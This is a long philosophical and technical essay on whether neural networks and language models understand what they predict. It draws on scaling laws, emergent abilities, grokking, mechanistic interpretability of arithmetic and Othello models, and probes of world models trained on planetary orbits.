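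Dennett's *intentional stance* connects success with understanding in a different way. We can predict how a piece of wood will behave from its physical properties, and how a chainsaw will behave from its function. To predict what people will do, we usually have to mention what they believe and want. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) applies this idea to language models. If treating a model as though it understands a question is the best way to predict its answer, then on Dennett's view that is a reason to say it does understand. The paper notes that we sometimes talk this way about machines only for convenience, as when someone says a chainsaw "doesn't want to start". A mechanic who finds a blocked fuel line no longer needs to mention what the saw wants. A detailed account of how a network works might likewise make talk of its understanding unnecessary, although a complete account of the brain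 could make talk of our own understanding unnecessary too.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Kantian and nativist critics can still object that a network won't grasp objects, space or causes unless someone designs it to. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI that designers should stop trying to build in such knowledge. He says researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and did better for a while, but simpler methods then overtook them by using far more computation, which kept getting cheaper.

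Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" takes chess as its first example. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through a massive number of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but networks that learned from data later did much better.

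Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down. He wants engineers to build in only general methods that can discover things such as space, objects and symmetries, instead of building these in directly. He admits that networks for vision still have a few built-in features, such as scanning the whole image with the same filter. He therefore doesn't contradict Goodman's point that every learner needs a bias, but recommends weak, general biases over detailed ones.

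Sutton's history is good evidence about performance but much weaker evidence about understanding, and chess may even count against a link between the two. Those who had tried to program in chess knowledge complained that people didn't play by brute search, and Sutton doesn't deny it. A follower of Searle could say that Deep Blue proves how far a machine can get without understanding anything. But the history does undermine the confident prediction that a machine will fail unless people supply its concepts.

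Many people cite the essay in support of ever larger language models, but Sutton does not. In a 2025 interview he said that these models learn to imitate what people would say, when they should learn from the results of their own actions.

### How loss falls as computation grows

Sutton's examples show that more computation helps, but not by how much. Researchers have found that the loss on held-back data falls in a regular way. A simple form of the relationship is

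*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *aC*^(−*k*)

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *a* and *k* are constants that researchers fit to their results. *L*∞ is the loss that remains however good the model is, because earlier words rarely determine the next one completely. The other term is the reducible loss. The relationship is called a power law because this term depends on a power of *C*.

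Suppose *k* is 0.05. Multiplying the computation by 10 multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another factor of 10 cuts what is left by 11% again. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times as much computation. A larger exponent makes an enormous difference:

| Exponent *k* | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve it |
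|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.07 | 15% | 20,000 times |
| 0.35 | 55% | 7 times |

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report exponents ranging from 0.07 to 0.35, based on a 2017 study of images, speech and text by Joel Hestness and colleagues. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar laws for language models, and the idea became famous. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size that had been trained with about the same computation but much less text.

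The exact constants in these laws depend on the data and the training method, but engineers still use such curves to choose a model's size before an expensive training run. The laws describe only pretraining, however, and developers have since put more and more computation into reinforcement learning. Patel said in 2025 that he knew of no relationship for reinforcement learning as clean as the power law for pretraining.

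### From lower loss to new abilities

As their loss falls, models also become able to do new things. Jason Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that some abilities are *emergent*, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. Their examples included following a logical argument and interpreting figures of speech. On many tests of such abilities, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. This encouraged the idea that a model might suddenly understand a subject once it was large enough.

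Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Suppose a model has to copy a 20-digit account number, and its chance of getting each digit right improves steadily:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

If only perfect copies of a number count, there will be almost no success at first and then a rapid rise, even though no single digit suddenly became easier to copy. This assumes that mistakes on different digits are independent. Schaeffer's group found the same effect in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT models. If the correct answer is 5824, then 5724 and 1193 are equally wrong when only exact answers count. When the researchers instead counted how many changes would correct each answer, the sudden jumps largely turned into gradual improvement.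 They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

The new ability is still real, and the change from 12% to 82% matters a great deal in practice, because a bank can't use a payment system that gets 18 digits out of 20 right. The reply removes a reason to think that something inside the model changed abruptly. But a smooth curve doesn't rule out abrupt changes, because many small inner changes, or a single large one that affects only some questions, could also produce it.

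Cognitive scientists also use "emergent" to describe a property of a whole that none of its parts has. Dennett thinks all comprehension is emergent in this sense, and his view does not require it to appear suddenly or surprise anyone.

### Whether the scaling hypothesis can be falsified

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims that people call the "scaling hypothesis". The weak one is that loss falls as a power of computation. They consider it uninteresting by itself but testable, since measurements could refute it, for example by showing that loss stops falling as computation grows. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider this interesting but, as it stands, untestable, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model fails at something, a supporter can always say that a larger one will succeed.

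Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests would settle the matter, even if someone named an ability in advance. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists infer a common ability behind the scores. According to a 2024 analysis they cite, language models' results on IQ tests lack the pattern that would justify this inference. They therefore regard reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 as effectively meaningless. They don't conclude that models lack intelligence, because something can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

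Defenders of scaling could respond by making exact predictions. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation halves a model's error rate on a single step, and the error has fallen from 10% to 5% to 2.5% so far. The model's success rate on 20-step tasks should have risen from 12% to 36% to 60%, and the next tenfold increase should bring it to about 78%. If defenders record that prediction before the training run and the model then succeeds only 50% of the time, the prediction was wrong. OpenAI made a similar prediction in 2023, estimating GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

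Supporters of the strong hypothesis could also point out that many respectable theories leave the details open. Darwin's theory doesn't say which species will evolve next, and biologists test it through more specific claims about fossils and genes. This is a fair defence of the strong hypothesis as a guide to research, provided its supporters produce specific claims and give up those that fail. The weak hypothesis is also harder to refute than it looks. If the loss levelled off, a supporter could blame repetitive data or a poor split of computation between model size and training text, and the second explanation would have been correct before 2022.

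Successful forecasts of test scores would show that capability grows predictably with computation, but Searle could accept this and still deny that capability amounts to understanding. The link to understanding depends on the compression argument, particularly on whether networks that predict well contain models of what they predict. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin regard this as an open empirical question that researchers have begun to answer by looking inside trained networks.

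### Sutskever's change of view

Hinton still says that language models understand, but Sutskever has become more doubtful about scaling. Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), when he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research. He said that pretraining data is finite and that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

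Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". For example, a model asked to fix a bug can introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the programmer points this out. He compared such a model to a student who practises for a programming contest for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He would expect a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well to have the better career. He also said that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the amount of data a model trains on and knows much less, but somehow knows it more deeply.

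Sutskever did not take back his claim about prediction, and he still described pretraining data as the whole world as people have projected it onto text. The two interviews are consistent if perfect prediction would require understanding and if actual models fall well short of perfect prediction, making up the difference with a great deal of memorised technique. The compression argument was supposed to make this unlikely, and the contest results of his two students would not reveal it.

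## Do trained networks replace stored cases with general principles?

A contest result would not show which of Sutskever's students had only memorised techniques, but researchers can inspect how a neural network reaches its answers, at least when the task is small. The sceptics would be largely right about AI if training only ever stored cases and shortcuts. But if training sometimes replaces stored cases with a compact rule, it is harder to maintain that learning from examples can't go beyond them.

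### Grokking

The clearest evidence comes from modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The result is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by the modulus. Because the numbers wrap around, there are finitely many sums, and researchers can test a network on all of them.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of this kind. A transformer's attention layers copy information from one position in the input to another, and its other layers process the information at each position. The researchers trained a transformer on half of the entries in a table of division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

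The transformer got nearly all of its training entries right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half of the table until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get almost everything right. Anyone who had tested it after 10,000 steps would have concluded that it could only memorise. The researchers called this late improvement *grokking*, after Robert Heinlein's word for a deep, alien kind of understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

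Not every table led to grokking. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks learned their training entries but never did well on the rest in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### The clock inside the network

Late success on new cases does not show how a network produces its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out for a single-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113), about 3,830, and quickly memorised them. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, it could also do nearly all of the sums it had never seen.

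The method it had found uses a clock face almost literally. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding these gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

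For 9 and 5, the first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, so the answer is 2.

The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct. On a single clock with 113 positions, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore uses five clocks. Moving from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a turn on the first clock, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

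Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except the five improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. The activity of 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing that activity with values calculated from the formula did not change accuracy.

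They also tracked when the clocks developed by removing the five frequencies at different points in training and measuring how much worse the network did on its *training* sums. Removing them wouldn't hurt a network that had only memorised those sums, so a growing drop in performance shows that the network has begun to use the clocks. For the first 1,400 passes it only memorised. The clocks formed gradually over the next 8,000, while its performance on new sums stayed poor. The sudden improvement came after that, as the memorised answers faded. A jump in a test score can therefore be the last stage of a gradual change inside the network.

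### Why the stored cases disappeared

Memorised answers and clocks fit the 3,830 training sums equally well, so the sums alone can't explain why the network moved from one to the other. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if shrinking it would raise the loss. The clocks give the right answers with smaller weights than the memorised solution needs, so the memorised solution gradually disappears. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never grokked.

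*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this into a theory. Each additional memorised case needs larger weights, but a rule needs weights of the same size however many cases it covers. Memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the rule when there are few enough cases. The researchers predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if trained further on a much smaller set of sums, and it did.

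This fits the argument that prediction favours compression, but it also supports Goodman, because both solutions fit the data and the network settled on one only because training favoured small weights. Kantians are right that the learner had to contribute something here, although a preference for small weights has nothing to do with circles, addition or any other concept. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues trained a network on the division table without it and that network still grokked.

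The network can do much less than a person who has learned modular arithmetic. It can't add modulo 114, because it has no symbol for 113. Most training also does not look like this. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual setup. Still, for addition modulo 113, the network went from 3,830 cases to a method that covers all 12,769.

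Nor do networks always find the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. (A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job.)

Failing to find a general principle in a network is weak evidence that it has none. Researchers used to think that networks multiply modulo a prime in a much messier way than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had analysed the networks with the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 3² = 2 and 3³ = 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers described the numbers by their exponents, they found clocks again.

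### How language models add

Training only on sums modulo 113 strongly favours learning a rule for them, but language models learn arithmetic incidentally from text that is mostly about other things. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and found that they do arithmetic in a much less orderly way than the clock method.

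To find the circuit for arithmetic, researchers ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem, and measured how much the answer shifted. The components that mattered accounted for 96% of the smaller Llama model's performance. In each of its later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for each of the four basic operations.

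The researchers matched 91% of these units to a simple pattern. One unit activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers from 140 to 160. No single rule determines the answer, but only 158 satisfies all three.

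When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy stayed well above zero partly because other rules still applied to the same problems. They also studied copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. The rules were already present in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and they accumulated from then on. Switching off 25 relevant units in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a general method replacing the rules. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised sums.

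Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and about Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent each number as a position along a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Together these form a kind of helix. They argue that the models add by rotating around the circles, much as the small transformer does.

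Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving GPT-J one sum and replacing its internal activity with the helix position of the answer to a different sum. The model then favoured the second answer. At some layers, a description of the helix that used 9 numbers worked better than a general-purpose statistical summary that used 27. But they couldn't find the step at which the model combines the sines and cosines, and their evidence was weaker for Llama. GPT-J also gets about one in five sums of numbers below 100 wrong, which wouldn't happen if it carried out the clock method exactly.

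The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A circle that repeats every 10 numbers represents the last digit, and one that repeats every 2 represents whether a number is odd or even. A unit that responds to sums ending in 8 could be one of many unrelated rules or one reading from a clock. It should be possible to tell which, because a clock treats all numbers alike. Nikankin and colleagues found units that respond to only some of the problems that fit their pattern, which looks more like a collection of rules, or at best a very imperfect clock.

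*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found more generality. Llama 3.1 8B apparently uses the same mechanism to add hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 in ordinary base 10, then converts 14 into 2, for February. The researchers traced the addition to just 28 units. Using one procedure for several subjects is much of what we mean by having a principle, although the study tested only addition in one model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cautions against relying on the circles alone, because language models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ in the structure that uses these representations.

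These language models are all small by today's standards, and they answered without writing out any intermediate steps. Larger models may add differently.

Grammar gives clearer evidence of a general rule. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, models were trained only on text in which each verb came right next to its subject. They could have fitted all this text by making each verb agree with the nearest noun. But when new sentences put many words between the subject and the verb, the models still used the right verb form, as in "the keys to the cabinet *are*".

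### The board inside Othello-GPT

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on moves from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. In this board game, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over any opposing discs that it traps in a line. The training data listed only the squares played, with no description of the board, but the model learned to name a legal next move with an error rate of about 0.01%.

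The researchers then trained a *probe*, a separate small network, to work out what was on each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when they used an untrained copy of the model.

Millière and Buckner point out that such decoding shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether Othello-GPT does, Li's group changed its internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour. The model then predicted the legal moves for the altered board with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, so the model can't have been recalling a similar position from training.

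In 2023, Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of by color. As with multiplication, a structure that had looked complicated turned out to have a simple description.

The main criticism came in 2024, when Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues examined how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. A typical rule applies when a player has just used a certain square and discs occupy certain squares beside it. A person would apply a single rule to every line on the board. Nikankin and colleagues remark that a collection of heuristics can be enough for a board game, but no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result in arithmetic.

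Despite this criticism, Othello-GPT still has a world model, since its inner board mirrors the real one and it uses that board to choose moves. But it keeps the board up to date with shortcuts, which are rules tied to particular squares. Those rules would not help it play on a 10 × 10 board, which someone who knows Othello could do straight away.

### Steering a feature

Such structures are harder to find in a large language model, because researchers don't know in advance what it represents, and each unit usually helps to represent many things. The leading hypothesis is that a model represents each thing by a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many units. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. But Beckmann and Queloz cite an estimate that it has room for 100,000 if the angles can be anywhere between 88° and 92°. The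 directions then interfere slightly, but this rarely matters, because unrelated things, such as the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics, seldom come up in the same text.

Researchers separate these overlapping patterns by training a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild a layer's activity from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The few nonzero numbers often correspond to things people recognise, which researchers call *features*. Researchers at Anthropic used this method to find the Golden Gate Bridge pattern and millions of others in Claude 3 Sonnet.

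They checked that many different descriptions of the bridge activated the feature, and that nothing else activated it as strongly. Then they *steered* the model by fixing the feature at a high value. The model described itself as the bridge and brought conversations on any subject back to it.

Steering is a less precise test than the one on Othello-GPT, where changing one square in the model's internal representation of the board changed its predicted legal moves to match. Amplifying the bridge feature made the model's answers keep returning to the bridge, which doesn't show that the feature helps it reach correct conclusions. The feature was also set to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the range in which the model usually works.

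In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported a more precise experiment on a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It must have been combining two facts, not just repeating a phrase that links Dallas with Austin.

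Researchers still disagree about how much the features found by sparse autoencoders reflect the model itself. Beckmann and Queloz note that an autoencoder may split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts.

### Three kinds of understanding in one model

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to argue that it is a mistake to ask whether language models in general understand. We should ask which mechanism produces a particular answer. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

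- *Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways in which a thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is an example.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts and keeps track of changes. The link between Dallas and Texas fits this description, and so does Othello-GPT's board.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a compact circuit that produces them all, as the clocks do for sums modulo 113.

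A model can have all three and still use shortcuts. The larger Llama models, for example, may have a general circuit for adding months and a collection of heuristics for subtraction.

These kinds are useful for sorting the evidence, but they are less neatly ranked than Beckmann and Queloz suggest. The best example of the highest kind is a tiny network that has a principle for adding 9 and 5. Unlike Claude, it connects the symbol for 9 only to other numbers, not to nine of anything.

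### Fractured or polyphonic

Freeborn notes that people wonder both how AI systems could do so much without understanding and how they could fail so badly if they understood anything. He thinks both reactions are reasonable, because networks have real but *fractured* understanding. It works in patches, often in terms that don't match the subject's natural parts, and few general principles connect the patches.

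One of Freeborn's own networks, for example, learned the shape of an imaginary landscape with gentle ripples, a central peak and a crater. A formula with three terms, one for each feature, describes the landscape exactly. The network trained on 262,144 points but had only about 700 weights, so it couldn't store them all. It found a much shorter description that also works for new points in the same area, which is roughly what Freeborn, following Dennett, means by finding a real pattern.

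But the network built the landscape by joining flat pieces at different angles, because each of its units can only output zero or a straight slope. The pieces fit the landscape well wherever there were training points. Outside that area, the formula's ripples continue forever, while the network eventually continues in a straight line. EQUATION, the program that calculates falling distances from a formula, would keep following its formula for any input.

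Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, object that "fractured" suggests a unity that has been lost. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, with new jurors each morning reading the notes left by the previous ones. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner. No juror grasps the whole case, but the jury still reaches a verdict. They call this organisation *polyphonic*, meaning that several mechanisms of uneven quality work at the same time and can support, replace or drown out one another.

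We assume that a person who explains a disease well can probably also diagnose it. In a polyphonic system, where several mechanisms contribute to an output, explaining and diagnosing may depend on different mechanisms, so success at one is much weaker evidence of ability at the other. The system may also have a sound procedure and still answer wrongly because shortcuts had more influence on the output.

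Queloz and Beckmann say that polyphony can make a model more efficient and more robust. Whether it is a strength probably depends on the subject. Arithmetic has a method that always works, so mixing in rules that are usually right only adds errors. A doctor with a puzzling patient has no such method, and may do better with several partial methods than with one.

### Whether the definitions make success too easy

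These accounts may set the standard so low that networks are bound to meet it. Suppose someone measures how far a spring stretches under a thousand weights, and a spreadsheet fits a straight line to the results. The line reduces a thousand measurements to two numbers, tracks a real regularity and predicts new measurements. On Freeborn's definition, the spreadsheet seems to understand springs a little, which most people would take as a reason to reject the definition.

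Freeborn calls his account "deliberately thin" and intends it to help people find out exactly where they disagree. He doesn't claim that it captures the ordinary meaning of understanding, or that meeting it is enough for the understanding scientists aim at. Understanding comes in degrees on his account, so the spreadsheet would have very little.

Under Freeborn's definition, a system that only memorises has no understanding. This excludes LOOK-UP, the program that stores observed falling distances, and the networks that never generalised beyond their training entries for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*. Whether a network meets the standard is therefore a matter of fact, even if the standard is low.

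Queloz and Beckmann defend asking what language models understand against a more radical critic, who would describe the models only in mathematical terms. They imagine a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. The mathematical description doesn't help her, because it is the same whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. A high benchmark score doesn't show whether the model is right about this patient. She also can't check the model's record on similar cases without knowing which cases are similar, and that depends on the disease. She needs to know whether the model's answer depends on what causes the disease or only on how people write about it. In their view, her question amounts to asking whether the model understands.

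Their standard is also stricter than Freeborn's, because a model must have a sound circuit and use it reliably on the right problems, and that circuit must determine the answer. GPT-J might fail this test for addition even if Kantamneni and Tegmark are right that it adds using the "Clock" algorithm.

The doctor's problem shows that we have to distinguish good processes from bad ones, but not that the good ones amount to understanding. A pilot has to know whether her altimeter is responding to air pressure or is stuck at a plausible height, but nobody says that a working altimeter understands altitude. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that an altimeter tracks a single connection, while a good diagnosis depends on many connections between causes, symptoms and treatments. That difference is real, though a critic like Searle would say it is one of complexity and not of kind.

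### What would change each side's mind

Small networks can do more than store cases, but it is still reasonable to doubt that general-purpose language models do. The strongest evidence that they do would be a single circuit that adds numbers of any length, including numbers longer than any in the training text, and that the model can't add without, especially if copies saved during training showed narrow rules fading as the circuit formed. Nikankin and colleagues saw the opposite in Pythia.

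The case that language models learn principles would be weaker if larger models added more accurately only because they had more narrow rules. It would also be weaker if Llama could still add months with the 28 units switched off, or if models kept failing on whatever was rare in their training text. Experiments with networks trained on planetary orbits test for failures of this kind by looking at the networks' outputs rather than their internals.

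Searle would not be persuaded by this, because a clock made of sines and cosines is still a formal program. Discoveries in neuroscience could more easily challenge his appeal to the brain's special causal powers. If neuroscientists explained how people understand a sentence or a sum entirely in terms of circuits like these, his followers would have to say what those powers contribute.

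## Does accurate performance show a grasp of the underlying rule?

Few people who rely on an AI system can inspect its circuits, so they judge it by its answers. It therefore matters whether accurate answers show that the system has learned the underlying rule. People can make accurate predictions without knowing the rule. Kepler predicted the planets' positions better than anyone before him, but he thought the sun pushed them around their orbits with a force inversely proportional to distance. Newton's law of gravitation came nearly eighty years later, and it also explained tides, comets and falling objects.

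### A network in Kepler's position

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the kind of data Kepler used, records of planets' positions over time. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins so that the transformer could treat an orbit like a text and predict the next token. After training on 20 billion tokens, it predicted orbits accurately in solar systems it had never seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

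To find out whether the transformer had also learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers devised an *inductive bias probe*. A few examples always fit many rules, so the way a learner extends them shows which features of the data it relies on. One of their simpler cases is a walker on a line with five positions, who starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The probe has four steps:

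- Choose the world model to test for. It assigns a *state* to every sequence, which here is the walker's final position.
- Invent small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For example, toss a coin to label each position 0 or 1, and give every sequence the label of the position where it ends.
- Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task, which means training it a little further on about 100 labelled examples.
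- Compare the copies' answers on new sequences.

The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. A learner that relies on position will give them the same answer, regardless of how the coins fell. Across many tasks, it will also give different answers to sequences that end at different positions. The probe scores these two properties separately, with 0 for a network that ignores the state and 1 for a perfect result. Both scores are needed because a network that always answered 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

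For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next under Newton's laws. The correct answer to each task was a simple function of these quantities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Asking for the force

The researchers also tested whether the transformer could predict the force directly. Newton's law of gravitation is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

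They then repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems. In these simulations a planet's mass has no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. But the fine-tuning data included two true forces from every test system, and only the distance changes within a system, so someone who knew the inverse-square rule could have calculated the rest.

A method called symbolic regression then searched for a short formula that matched the transformer's predictions. It didn't find Newton's law for any of the five samples. One formula was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. Another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The researchers ran the same search on a simple predictor that was given the true states and used the forces from the two most similar known cases. That search found Newton's law for all five samples.

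The experiment by Vafa and colleagues is good evidence that the fine-tuned transformer had no law of gravitation. They go a little beyond this evidence in concluding that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, much like the collections of heuristics that other researchers have found inside networks that do arithmetic. They call the five samples "galaxies", but each was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. Symbolic regression returns some formula whatever points it receives, so we should expect five unrelated formulas even if the predictions follow no short formula at all.

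A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained only on orbits, may be a poor guide to large general models. The researchers therefore ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true forces at ten of them, which the prompt called only "outcomes", and had to fill in the rest. In one example, the outcome was 0.0000291 where the squared distance from the sun was 728.3. By the last position the squared distance had fallen to 656.5, so the inverse-square rule gives 0.0000291 × 728.3/656.5, or about 0.0000323.

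Most of the models' answers were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so the most likely explanation is that they didn't recognise where it applied. With only five solar systems and one style of prompt, the test can't show how general that failure is.

### Othello again

The probe gave mixed results on the walker and on the board game Othello. The table compares transformers with the LSTM and Mamba-2, two kinds of network that carry memory from one step to the next.

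| Network | Walker: same position, same answer | Walker: different positions told apart | Othello: same board, same answer | Othello: different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, without that training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, trained on sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on sequences | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

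Every trained network almost always predicted a legal move, but training the transformer to predict Othello games did not improve either of its scores. This result and the work on Othello-GPT can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In the Othello-GPT work, researchers found a representation of the board inside a network and changed the network's moves by editing it. A network may use such a representation to pick legal moves and still not rely on it when it has to learn something new from a hundred examples.

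Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks rely instead on which moves are legal next. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three moves, so training a network only to name legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. Many Othello boards also share the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong one that allowed exactly the right moves. The networks were also worse at distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves. The training task never required part of the rule, which convincingly explains how the networks could predict accurately without learning it.

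Another of their results is more favourable to the networks. They trained the transformer to say whether black or white had more discs on the board. It was right 75% of the time when trained from scratch and 96% when it had first learned to predict games. Learning the games had evidently taught it something useful about boards, although its probe scores hadn't improved.

The researchers say that networks with better probe scores also do better on new tasks like this. They report correlations of up to 0.97 between performance and a ratio that combines the two scores, but they omit the signs of the correlations. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlation between that ratio and accuracy on one of the tasks is −0.96. An untrained network had by far the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy. The ratio is therefore a bad predictor of how well a network will learn new tasks, though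 this doesn't affect the orbit experiments.

### Whether fine-tuning spoils the evidence

The most direct published criticism, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), argues that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. Fine-tuning usually starts by attaching a new output layer with random weights, and the first corrections can distort the rest of the network to suit that layer.

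Their alternative leaves the network unchanged and trains only a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the network's internal activity and so has very little capacity to learn physics on its own. They then test the probe on simulations outside the range of the training data. When they repeated the orbit experiment, they could read the inverse-square pattern from the unaltered network. Across their tests, the correlation between the probe's readings and the true quantities could exceed 0.90, while fine-tuning could reduce it to about 0.05. The fine-tuned orbit network had discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

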